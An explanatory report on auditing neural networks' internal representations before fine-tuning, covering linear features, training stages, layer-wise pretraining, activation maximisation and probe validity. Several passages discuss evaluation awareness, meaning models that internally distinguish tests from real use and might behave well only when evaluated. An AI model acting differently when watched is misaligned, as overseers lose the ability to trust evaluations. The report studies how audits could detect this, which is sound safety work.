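# Auditing the intermediate representations of neural networks before fine-tuning

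## What does it mean to audit a network's intermediate representations before fine-tuning?

Auditing a neural network's intermediate representations means inspecting what the network computes between its input and its output. An audit before fine-tuning takes place after the network's long, broad initial training and before the shorter, narrower training that fits it for a job such as answering customers' questions. An audit is useful at this point because, if it reveals something worrying, the people in charge can still change the fine-tuning, go back to an earlier copy of the network, or use a different network.

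### Layers, activations and features

Each layer of a deep neural network takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. The activations of the middle layers, taken as an encoding of the input, are the intermediate representations. Nobody designs this encoding. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, points out that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

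A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes. The network encodes features in lists of numbers, and each list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Each feature corresponds to a direction in this space, and the further a point lies along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of cats. Different cats score high on furriness, pointed ears and many other features, so their points lie near one another and form a cat region.

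In an invented layer with only three numbers, furriness lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). A photograph of a cat produces the activations (2, 1, 5). Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives a furriness score of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 5 = 2.0. A photograph of a teapot produces (0.5, −0.5, 5) and scores −0.1. This score is the projection of the activations onto the feature's direction. Real layers have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

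The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks encode features as directions, and it holds only in part. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) separate a strong version, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak one, in which some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. For example, some language models encode the days of the week as a circle. The weak version survives partly because it is hard to refute. Lee and colleagues argue that such a claim is definite only when it names the model, the place in the model, the definition of the feature and the dataset. This is a problem for an audit before fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes the model, and a claim about the original may not hold for the fine-tuned one.

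Transformers, the design behind today's language models, have a convenient structure for this sort of reading. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token gets a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to, the residual stream. A layer contains an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, which transforms the information at each token separately. Leaving out some rescaling, the update at layer k is

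hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + aₖ + mₖ

where h is the residual stream, a is what the attention module adds and m is what the perceptron adds. The stream at any depth is therefore the starting vector plus everything that the layers so far have written into it. An auditor can stop at layer 12, project h₁₂ onto a direction and get a score for a feature that later layers may also use. Looking at the entries of h₁₂ one at a time would work badly, since nothing in the design singles out individual entries, and a feature's direction can run across many of them.

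### The stages of training

Language models are trained in a fairly standard order. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and doesn't reliably answer questions. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on example requests paired with good responses. Preference training follows, often using direct preference optimization (DPO), which compares a better and a worse response to the same request and shifts the model towards the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores may reflect human preferences or come from a program that checks whether an answer is correct.

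*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives unusually full training figures for one family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining ran for up to 5.9 trillion tokens. It was followed by a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, weighted towards code, mathematics and question answering, and then a stage of 50 or 100 billion tokens that taught the model to handle long documents. For the larger of the two sizes, with 32 billion weights, these three stages took about 47 days, while SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning together took about nine.

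Not all developers follow this order. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the training stages of several open models, including Apertus 1.5, where reinforcement learning comes before DPO. One branch of Olmo 3 skips SFT and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment of training. An audit point is a checkpoint at which somebody examines the internal features before training continues. Any boundary between training stages could serve as an audit point, though the line between "before" and "after" fine-tuning is less sharp than the terms suggest. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the midtraining data to prepare the model for post-training, so the Olmo 3 base model an auditor examines has already been trained on some material of the kind used in post-training.

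Several finished models descend from each Olmo 3 base model, so one audit of the base could in principle inform all of them. This is a better argument for auditing before post-training than the computing it would save, because stopping a bad 32-billion-weight model at that point would save only nine days of computing out of 56.

### How an audit differs from a test and from monitoring

A behavioural test gives the model inputs and judges its outputs. It requires only black-box access, which means the auditor can query the system and see its answers. Auditing internals requires white-box access, which includes the weights and activations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes both kinds of access and a third, outside-the-box access, which covers documentation, training data and the developer's own findings. This third kind helps an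 auditor decide where to look.

Behavioural tests are fast and cheap, and Barez and colleagues regard them as essential but also list three limitations. Two models can give identical answers on a test set while computing them differently, one by a sound method and the other by a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs. A model may recognise that it is being evaluated and change its behaviour. And if the weights change after a test, the results describe an earlier version of the model. Auditing the model's internals may help with the first two limitations but not the third. An audit before fine-tuning always has this third limitation, because fine-tuning changes the weights.

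Monitoring happens later still, on the finished model and the inputs real users send. It may also involve reading activations, with much the same tools as an audit. The two differ in timing, so monitoring examines the weights that are actually running, but only once the model is in use.

### The older argument for looking inside

The case for inspecting how a system works is older than today's language models. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, presented it in the 2013 essay *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* as a common view in the field and a starting point for questions. Testing a system from outside gives some confidence that it will behave as intended, and inspecting how it works makes further checks possible. The essay quotes a 2009 work by Nusser, which explains that engineers in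 safety-related fields distrust even neural networks that score very well on the available data, because nobody can feasibly prove that the networks will perform well on every possible combination of inputs.

A reply in *Transparency in safety-critical systems*, the forum thread that Muehlhauser opened to discuss the essay, illustrates the point with quicksort, a standard method for sorting lists. Quicksort will probably look fast in every test on a thousand large random lists. But certain rare lists make it extremely slow, and an attacker who reads the code can construct one. The code contains information about how quicksort behaves on every possible input, while random testing covers only a tiny fraction of them.

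Muehlhauser was unsure how far this goes, mainly because of scale. A logical system with 200 rules may be easier to understand than a probabilistic network with 200 nodes, but it is unclear whether that holds with 100,000 of each. Muehlhauser also wondered how much of a system's transparency comes from the system itself and how much from the quality of the interface people use to inspect it. One participant in the thread doubted that transparency helps at all once a system is complex enough.

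The doubt about scale still applies. Even the small language models that researchers now study have billions of weights, and having all of them on disk makes a model transparent only in a technical sense. Muehlhauser's essay focused mainly on methods that are legible from the start, such as logical rules, but also mentioned early attempts to extract rules from neural networks. Auditing intermediate representations is closer to those attempts, because auditors start with an opaque system and try to build the interface afterwards.

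### Who would carry out such an audit

A developer is best placed to audit its own base model because it has the weights, the training data and any intermediate checkpoints it saved, and it decides how the model will be trained next. Developers already look inside their models. Anthropic reported in 2026 that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5 appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use. That finding was about a finished model, but a developer could look for the same distinction in the base model months earlier, before making many of the later training decisions.

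The other setting is an organisation that downloads an open-weight model and plans to fine-tune it. Anyone can adapt such a model because its weights are public, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) describes fine-tuning for a language or a specialised domain as a common kind of reuse. The organisation has full access to the activations, but it often knows little about where the model came from and may have no base model to inspect. Ettinger and colleagues note, for example, that Qwen 3 32B, a widely used Chinese model, has no released base version. For this organisation, "before fine-tuning" means before its own fine-tuning, and someone else may already have fine-tuned the model. A few projects publish far more; the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), for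 example, announces checkpoints from every major stage, expressly so that outsiders can reproduce and audit each one.

Current guidance for such organisations relies on other kinds of evidence. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that fine-tuning can weaken a model's built-in protections while leaving its performance intact. They also concede that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves". They propose a cryptographic signature, which confirms that the file is the one its developer published but cannot reveal what the developer trained into it. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that the two companies and their partners released the Model Risk Bench, a set of tools that combines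 risk definitions, evaluations and corrective training, in December 2026. It also describes a safety index, built on the same risk categories, that tests models with harmful and legitimate requests. Even ordinary evaluation is incomplete. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models and found that only one met four evaluation approaches they propose for such models, while most met none.

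### Five conditions

Suppose an auditor searches a base model for a feature meaning "this text is a test". Such a feature matters because a model that can tell a safety evaluation from real use could behave well only in the evaluation. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that leading models develop an internal distinction between the two without being explicitly trained to. The auditor's finding supports a conclusion about the finished assistant only if five conditions hold.

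The auditor must be able to read the feature from the model's activations. The auditor might run exam papers and ordinary documents through the model and search the activations for a direction that separates them. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict a property from frozen activations. A search for one direction in one layer can miss the distinction if the model encodes it along a curve or spreads it over several layers.

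The reading also has to be valid, meaning that the direction tracks the concept in its label. Exam papers have numbered questions and lettered options, so a direction for "numbered list" would separate the two piles well. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a small exploratory analysis pointed to formatting features rather than to a clean feature for awareness of being under test. A base model may well encode "this document is an exam" without encoding anything like "somebody is evaluating me", which is what the auditor wants to know about. Barez and colleagues' definition requires a feature to be causally relevant as well as correlated, so that strengthening or suppressing it in the activations changes the associated behaviour.

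An auditor can be right about the test feature and still overlook a more important one, such as a feature for "nobody will check this answer". Finding one direction for a concept also does not show that it is the only one. Barez and colleagues point out that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests need not be the whole of how the model represents refusal. Unlike quicksort's source code, which describes what happens on every input, activations exist only for the inputs that somebody runs. An auditor who reads them is therefore still working from a sample, although each item in it yields far more information than an answer alone would.

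Persistence is the condition specific to audits made before fine-tuning, because later training may leave the test feature alone, weaken it, move it to another direction or change what it responds to. After thousands of example conversations, a feature that responds to exam papers in the base model could come to respond to the artificial-sounding requests that evaluators write. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) attributes to SFT a critical role in shaping how models represent the difference between evaluation and deployment, which gives some reason to expect such changes. An auditor who applies the old direction to the fine-tuned model may be measuring something else without noticing.

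The last requirement is that the feature predicts the finished model's behaviour. The test feature could survive post-training unchanged and still have no effect on any answer, because behaviour depends on the readout, the way later computation turns a representation into the network's answer, and post-training can change the readout too. Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 5 describes a mild case, in which the model's representations largely distinguish tests from real use but the company had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour. The finished model may also have features that the base model lacked, and an auditor could find these only by comparing the two checkpoints, which is known as model diffing.

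## What did layer-by-layer pretraining make it possible to inspect?

An early comparison of a network's features before and after fine-tuning dates from 2010, when many researchers still built deep networks one layer at a time. This method, called greedy layer-wise pretraining, let them inspect each trained layer before adding the next. End-to-end training has since replaced it, but the experiments from that period are a simple test of whether features seen when training is paused survive further training.

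### One layer at a time

In end-to-end training, a program compares the network's output with the correct answer, works backwards through the layers to find how each weight contributed to the error (backpropagation), and adjusts all the weights together. Before 2006 this worked poorly for networks with many layers. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010), in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?*, describe the difficulty as circular, because the lower layers have to supply what the upper layers need, the upper layers have to make good use of it, and both keep changing.

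Layer-wise pretraining gets round this by giving each layer a task of its own. Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, introduced the version that started the revival of deep networks. In the form that became common, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Train layer one on raw inputs, such as images, without labels, so that it captures regularities in them.
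2. Freeze layer one and run the inputs through it to get its activations.
3. Train layer two without labels, using those activations as its input.
4. Freeze layer two and carry on upwards in the same way.
5. Add an output layer and train the whole network on labelled examples, changing the weights in every layer. This is the fine-tuning.

The procedure is "greedy" because it optimizes each layer for that layer's own task, without accounting for later layers.

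Researchers mostly used one of two building blocks. The first is the restricted Boltzmann machine, which has a set of visible units (for layer one, the pixels) and a set of hidden units (the layer's features). Each unit is either on or off, and each side gives probabilities for the other:

P(hᵢ = 1 | x) = σ(cᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ)

P(xⱼ = 1 | h) = σ(bⱼ + Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ hᵢ)

Here xⱼ is pixel j, hᵢ is hidden unit i, and Wᵢⱼ is the weight between them, used in both directions. The biases cᵢ and bⱼ set how readily each unit turns on when it receives no other input. The sigmoid function σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For example, a hypothetical hidden unit with a bias of −1 and weights of 2, 2 and −3 on three pixels detects the first two pixels without the third. When only those two are on, the total is 3 and the unit turns on with probability 0.95. If the third pixel is also on,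 the total falls to 0 and the probability to 0.5.

To train the machine, the program computes the hidden units from an image, reconstructs the image from them, and computes the hidden units again from the reconstruction. It then raises Wᵢⱼ if pixel j and unit i were on together more often for the real images than for the reconstructions, and lowers it if they were on together less often. Hinton called this rule contrastive divergence. A stack of these machines forms a deep belief network.

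The other building block is the denoising autoencoder. The program damages an image x, for instance by setting a random subset of its pixels to zero, and the layer has to restore the original. If C(x) is the damaged image, the layer computes

h = σ(c + W C(x)) and x̂ = σ(b + Wᵀ h)

where h is the layer's encoding, x̂ is the restored image, and Wᵀ is the same table of weights with rows and columns exchanged. Training then minimises the loss

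L = −Σⱼ [xⱼ log x̂ⱼ + (1 − xⱼ) log(1 − x̂ⱼ)]

in which x̂ⱼ counts as the probability that pixel j is on. For a pixel that really is on, a restored value of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss and a value of 0.1 adds 2.30. Copying the input would not help, because the input has holes in it. The layer has to learn which pixels tend to go together. A stack of such layers is a stacked denoising autoencoder.

In both versions, training can pause after each layer. Once the first layer is frozen, its response to a given image stays the same until fine-tuning begins and can be computed without the upper layers. A researcher could inspect the layer's features at that point and, at least in principle, retrain it before training the next one.

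Hinton and colleagues trained a deep belief network with three hidden layers and about 1.7 million weights on MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. Each layer took a few hours to train. They fed in the labels as extra input to the top layer, so the network could already classify digits before fine-tuning, with a 2.49% error rate on the test images. Fine-tuning with their own method, which trained the network to generate images together with their labels, cut the error to 1.39%, and further training on the full training set brought it to 1.25%. The layers were therefore useful before fine-tuning but not yet in their final state because, according to Hinton and colleagues, the weights in the lower layers are no longer the best ones once the upper layers have learned.

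Layer-by-layer pretraining also made it possible to inspect a network by running it in reverse. With a label such as "4" held fixed, the top two layers settled into a pattern that fitted it, and the layers below turned that pattern into an image. The image shows what the network as a whole associates with a 4, but not what any one unit contributes.

### Drawing what a unit responds to

Each weight of a first-layer unit corresponds to one pixel, so a researcher can display the unit's weights as an image and see, for example, a pen stroke. A second-layer unit's weights correspond to first-layer units rather than pixels, so a researcher cannot display them as an image.

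Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, proposed activation maximisation, a search for the image that excites a chosen unit most:

x* = arg max a(x; θ), over all x with ‖x‖ = ρ

The function a(x; θ) is the unit's activation for image x, θ is the network's weights, which stay fixed, and ‖x‖ is the overall size of the image's pixel values. Without the limit ρ, the search could raise the activation just by making the image more intense. The search starts from random pixels, computes how a small change to each pixel would affect the activation, and adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise it. It then rescales the image so that ‖x‖ matches the average for the training images, and repeats until the activation stops rising.

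This search isn't guaranteed to find the best image, since a third-layer unit's activation is a complicated function of the pixels. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts per unit and were surprised that most led to roughly the same picture. They also tested each unit's picture on the other units and found that it mainly activated the unit it came from.

### What fine-tuning did to the pictures

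In the 2010 experiment, Erhan and colleagues trained a deep belief network on InfiniteMNIST, which produces a practically endless supply of digits by bending and stretching the MNIST images. The network received 2.5 million updates without labels and then 7.5 million with labels. To compare the network before and after fine-tuning, they drew the same units at both points, using the weights for layer one and activation maximisation for layers two and three.

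The features grew more complex with depth. Units in the first layer detected strokes, units in the second seemed to detect parts of digits, and units in the third detected whole digits. Fine-tuning barely changed the visualizations of these features, even though it used three times as many updates as pretraining. The first layer changed least and the third changed most. Stacked denoising autoencoders gave similar results.

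Erhan and colleagues also visualised the features of a network trained only with labels. Its first layer still showed localised patterns, but its second and third layers were harder to interpret, and its features had little in common with those of the pretrained network.

They explained why the pictures stayed largely the same using the idea of a basin of attraction. Each setting of the network's weights is a location in a landscape, and the height there is the error. Training moves the network downhill, and a basin is a region from which every downhill path ends at the same low point. Early in training, the weights are small and the landscape is smooth, so a slight push can move the network into a neighbouring basin. As the weights grow in a network of sigmoid units, the landscape becomes more rugged and harder to cross. By the time fine-tuning starts, pretraining has already determined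 the basin, and fine-tuning only moves the network within it.

Some of their other experiments fit this account. They recorded the outputs of 50 pretrained and 50 ordinary networks throughout training and mapped them onto a plane. The two groups started in different regions and stayed there, and the pretrained group's region was much smaller. In another test, they drew each initial weight at random from the overall distribution of pretrained weights, which preserved the weights' sizes but not their arrangement. With two hidden layers, the test error on MNIST was 1.69%, compared with 1.77% for an ordinary random start and 1.37% for real pretraining. Most of the benefit therefore came from how the weights worked together, that is, from the features.

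In a third experiment, Erhan and colleagues replaced one million of the ten million training examples at a time and measured how much the finished network's outputs varied. Early examples had a large influence, as the account predicts, but so did the most recent ones, which in any fine-tuned network are the fine-tuning data.

### How much an auditor can take from this

The result is encouraging for auditing features before fine-tuning because, judging by the pictures, the features visible before fine-tuning were still there afterward. But the evidence is thin. The comparison was by eye, and Erhan and colleagues wrote that the weights did not change significantly "at least visually". The InfiniteMNIST experiments also used a single random starting point. Researchers have since used numerical scores to measure change at different depths in much larger networks.

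Each feature also had only one picture, which showed the input that excites the unit most but not the other inputs that excite it. A unit whose best image is a 7 might respond almost as strongly to some 1s, and fine-tuning could remove that second response without changing the picture. Erhan and colleagues acknowledge that one image "does not do justice" to such a feature. *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances*, a web page from Stanford, also shows the directions in which an image can vary around the one that excites the unit most.

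Small digits are an easy case too. In 2009, when Erhan and colleagues moved from 12 × 12 to 20 × 20 pixel patches of natural images, different starting points for the search no longer led to the same picture, and they suspected that the method had worked only because the data were simple. Earlier versions had produced less recognisable images, so *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) added several constraints to the search and got clearer images from larger networks. This helps the viewer, but some of that clarity comes from the constraints and not from the network.

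Looking at the wrong layer could also mislead researchers. In the 2009 work, the first layer of one deep belief network looked like a poor model of natural images. The researchers might have rejected the network if they had not also visualized layers two and three, which showed that it was learning something interesting.

The fine-tuning in the 2010 experiment was also unusually gentle. It used the same kind of images as pretraining and trained the network to name the digit, which accounts for much of the difference between images, so features for digit parts were already useful for the task. Fine-tuning that introduces new kinds of input, or rewards a behaviour that pretraining did not favour, is likely to change the network more. The basin account may not apply to later networks either, since it depends partly on sigmoid units, which most of them replaced with other functions.

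Nobody designed the training to make features legible. Restricted Boltzmann machines learn to model their input, and denoising autoencoders learn to reconstruct it from a corrupted copy. Any readable strokes are a by-product. The 2009 report notes that changing only the learning rate (the size of each training step) could give a restricted Boltzmann machine visibly different kinds of features. Some information may also never reach the layer the auditor inspects. Erhan and colleagues suggest that a restricted Boltzmann machine might leave out any part of its input that is statistically independent of the rest, even if that part matters for the label.

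### Why researchers dropped it

Researchers stopped using layer-wise pretraining when they found other ways to solve the training problem it addressed. In *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet*, Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon (2018) trace the change to a 2012 paper by Krizhevsky and colleagues on the image classifier AlexNet, which showed that modern techniques let a large network do without layer-wise initialisation. AlexNet used units whose output doesn't level off for large inputs as a sigmoid's does, randomly switched off units during training, and ran on fast graphics processors. It learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs in ImageNet.

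This is a little surprising because in the 2010 results, the advantage of pretraining did not shrink as the data grew, even at ten million examples, so more data alone would not have made the method obsolete. The change was not immediate everywhere. *Node-By-Node Greedy Deep Learning for Interpretable Features* (Wu and Magdon-Ismail, 2016) still describes layer-by-layer training as the current approach.

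Wu and Magdon-Ismail's paper is one of the few from this line of work that aims at legibility. They argue that when all the units in a layer learn together, one unit can mix several features because other units compensate. They therefore trained one unit at a time, each on its own portion of the data. On handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, the first-layer features looked much more like digits than those from ordinary layer-wise training. Training was also several times faster, but test accuracy was lower, at 93.1% compared with 93.3% for the ordinary method when pretraining used no labels, and 92.3% compared with 93.9% when it did.

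The evidence for legibility was again visual inspection, of nine units per method. In the version with labels, each unit trained only on examples of a single digit, so we would expect the result to resemble that digit. The experiment shows that, at least on a small problem, the training procedure can affect how readable a layer is with little loss of accuracy, but it doesn't show that a reader of those pictures would predict the network's behaviour any better.

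### Layer-wise training without the fine-tuning

Belilovsky and colleagues revived layer-wise training for a different purpose, to test whether layers have to learn together at all. They therefore used labels from the start and never fine-tuned the whole network. They attached a small classifier to each layer, trained the two together to recognise images, froze the layer, and then replaced the classifier with the next layer and a new classifier.

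With the simplest classifier, accuracy on ImageNet rose from about 23% after the first layer to about 80% after the eighth, counting an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's top five guesses. VGG-11, a standard 11-layer design, reached 67.6% on its first guess when trained layer by layer with slightly deeper temporary classifiers, compared with 67.9% when trained end to end. The best end-to-end network in the comparison, which was much deeper, reached 78.3%.

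They also measured how well a linear probe could distinguish image classes using each layer's activations. On a smaller image collection, this score rose layer by layer. Training with the simplest temporary classifiers raised it fastest in the early layers, but deeper classifiers led to a higher score in the later layers. So greedily training each layer to be as easy as possible to read with a linear classifier did not produce the most readable network in the end.

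Layer-by-layer pretraining is useful to an auditor because frozen layers don't change while later layers are trained. A layer the auditor inspects after step three has the same weights in the finished network, so its features will certainly persist unless somebody later fine-tunes the network. The auditor doesn't yet know how the upper layers will use those features.

### Block-wise training in 2025 and 2026

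Researchers still work on training networks in separate pieces, now usually blocks of several layers, mainly to save memory or to spread the work over many weakly connected computers. In *DiffusionBlocks*, Shing, Koyama and Akiba (2025) treat each block of a transformer as one step in removing noise, so that every block can train independently, and report results that match end-to-end training on several kinds of model. *Cumulative-Goodness Free-Riding in Forward-Forward Networks* (2026) studies a method in which each block learns to score an input high when it is paired with the correct label and low when it is paired with a wrong one. A separate classifier, trained afterwards on the frozen features, serves as a probe.

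The most direct test on language models, *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (Moon, Zaheer and colleagues, October 2026), split models of about 125 million and 400 million weights into two or four blocks. Each block except the last had a temporary head that predicted the next token, and no error signal passed between blocks. All the split models did worse than the models trained end to end. In the best design at the larger size, the loss was 0.027 higher with two blocks and 0.062 higher with four, so the four-block model typically gave the correct next token about 6% less probability. Splitting the larger model into four roughly halved the memory each computer needed, but the temporary heads increased computation by 27% to 66%, depending on their design.

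Moon and colleagues also found that the first block predicted the next token nearly as well as the whole stack. They call this representation myopia, because each block learns what helps its own prediction and does little to prepare features for the blocks above. An auditor of such a model could read a next-token prediction after each block, but would find less of the progression from simple to complex features that made the digit networks appealing.

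One failed design shows that a layer's own training score can be misleading. It trained the first block to produce activations that could be used to pick out the block's own later activations from among decoys. The block scored extremely well, but the language model built on it learned almost nothing. The block had solved the task by encoding each token's position in the text, with no information about what the text said.

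Block-wise training of language models is still a research subject. Moon and colleagues knew of no earlier measurement of this gap in models of even their modest size. They write that Shing and colleagues' language-model results cannot be compared with an end-to-end model's next-token loss, because DiffusionBlocks replaces that loss with a denoising one and Shing and colleagues scored the generated text with other measures. A large developer could be using something similar privately, but these results give it little reason to unless memory or communication between computers is the main constraint.

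### From layers to training stages

In Moon and colleagues' set-up, all the blocks learn at the same time, so block-wise training would not by itself restore the points in layer-by-layer pretraining when one layer was finished and the next had not started. Ordinary end-to-end training also lacks these points, because every step can change every layer. A developer can save a checkpoint at any step, but all the layers will still be changing at that step.

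The natural point to stop and inspect a network is now the end of a training stage, especially pretraining, when the whole network has learned one task and has not started the next. When layer one was trained alone, no later layers used its features, so a researcher could look at a stroke detector but couldn't remove it and see which answers changed. A base model already predicts the next token, so an auditor can alter a feature in layer 12 and see how the predictions change. But by then all the layers have adapted to one another. In 2006 a researcher who disliked layer one could retrain it before adding layer two, whereas an auditor who finds a bad feature in layer 12 of a base model has to deal with all the later layers that have learned to use it.

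## What does a probe show about a layer, and when does it mislead?

An auditor can save the activations of any layer of a base model, but they aren't labeled with what they represent. The standard way to find out whether they encode a given property is to train a linear probe on them. Probes take little compute to train and often score close to 100%, but a high score can mean much less than it seems to.

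### How a linear probe works

For a yes-or-no property, such as "this text is an exam", the probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w holds one weight per activation, b is an offset, and σ is the same sigmoid function as in the restricted Boltzmann machine. The result is the probability, according to the probe, that the property is present. For a property with several possible values, each value gets its own weights, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

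Training a probe takes four steps:

1. Collect labelled inputs, for instance 1,000 exam papers and 1,000 ordinary documents.
2. Run them through the model and save the activations at one layer. Every token has its own activations, so the auditor averages them over the text or takes those of the last token.
3. Adjust w and b to minimise the average of −log(probability given to the correct label), usually with a penalty on large weights. The model's own weights stay frozen.
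4. Score the probe on inputs that played no part in its training.

The trained w is a direction in the space of activations, and w · h is a projection onto it, like the furriness score. Many papers report a probe's AUROC, which is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

### Alain and Bengio's thermometers

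The method in this form goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). They trained probes at many depths of several image classifiers to predict the same classes as the full network. In ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, the probes' error fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 94% after the first block of layers, 76% after the seventh and 31% after the last. The fall was almost perfectly steady, although training only required the classes to be separable at the final layer.

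A probe measures how easily a linear classifier can extract a property from a layer, which is different from how much information the layer holds. A layer can't add information about the image; it can only pass on or lose what it receives from the previous layer. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference between information and ease of use with a photograph of a lion and a printout of an image file's raw code. The printout contains more information, but only the photograph would let a person recognize the lion in time to escape.

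In an untrained digit classifier with random weights, probe error fell from 8% at the input to 2% deeper in the small network. A good probe score therefore doesn't prove that training produced the feature.

### When the probe has learned the task itself

A probe is a trained model too, and with enough capacity it can learn a task that the layer does little to help with. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their real task was to label each word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always count as a preposition. A probe can do well on this only by memorising which word has which label. Selectivity is the difference between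 the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

Suppose an auditor tests whether layer 12 encodes whether a word names a person (the numbers here are invented). On 1,000 test words, a linear probe predicts 930 real labels and 610 control labels correctly, so its selectivity is 93% − 61% = 32 points. A larger probe with a hidden layer predicts 950 and 900 correctly, for a selectivity of 5 points. The larger probe is more accurate on the real labels, but it does nearly as well on the meaningless control labels, so its accuracy is weak evidence of what layer 12 encodes.

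Hewitt and Liang found much the same pattern. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, while a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity, the gap between the two scores, from 4.5 to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on parts of speech. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably improve selectivity.

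Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Probes on ELMo's first layer were 0.6 points more accurate than probes on its second, but 5.4 points less selective. One explanation is that the first layer makes words easier to identify, and knowing the word is often enough to guess its part of speech.

Control tasks have drawn two objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that they are too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in a control task, so the best possible solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based probe that scored 74.5% on the control labels, 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. That gap would have made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption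 that a representation can't help a probe predict random labels. Activations usually encode the word's identity, which is all that determines its control label.

Low selectivity is therefore inconclusive, and Barez and colleagues also treat it that way. A control is more useful when it is designed around the shortcut a probe is most likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the second control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 on one model and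 0.263 on the other.

### Counting the effort as well as the score

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with a measure that includes the effort needed to extract the labels from the activations. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. A label takes −log₂ p bits to send if a shared probe gives it probability p, so it takes about 0.15 bits when p is 0.9 and 1 bit when p is 0.5.

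Alice and Bob start without a trained probe. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels at full price, and both of them train the same probe on those. She uses it to send the next block, they retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1)

where K is the number of possible labels, t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, and pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the labels in the next one. If the layer encodes the property in a simple way, the probe becomes good early and the later blocks are cheap. Memorising takes many examples, so it produces a long code even if the final accuracy is high.

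On the same data from ELMo, sending every part-of-speech label without a probe would take about 5,100 kilobits. With a probe on the first layer's activations, it took 96 kilobits. The control labels took 515, although the accuracies were fairly close, at 97.5% for the real labels and 91.9% for the control labels. On ELMo's input layer, the probe was more accurate on the control labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), so selectivity was negative, but the code was still much shorter for the real labels (173 kilobits compared with 302). Voita and Titov repeated the test with ten probe designs and found that code length varied much less than accuracy, so an auditor would not need to search for a suitably limited probe.

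### When the model doesn't use the information

A selective probe shows that a layer encodes a property in an accessible form, but the rest of the network may not use it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) built training tasks for which a property was useless, then probed for that property. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with any answer. A probe still recovered tense from one such model's sentence representations with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% when the training data had mixed tenses.

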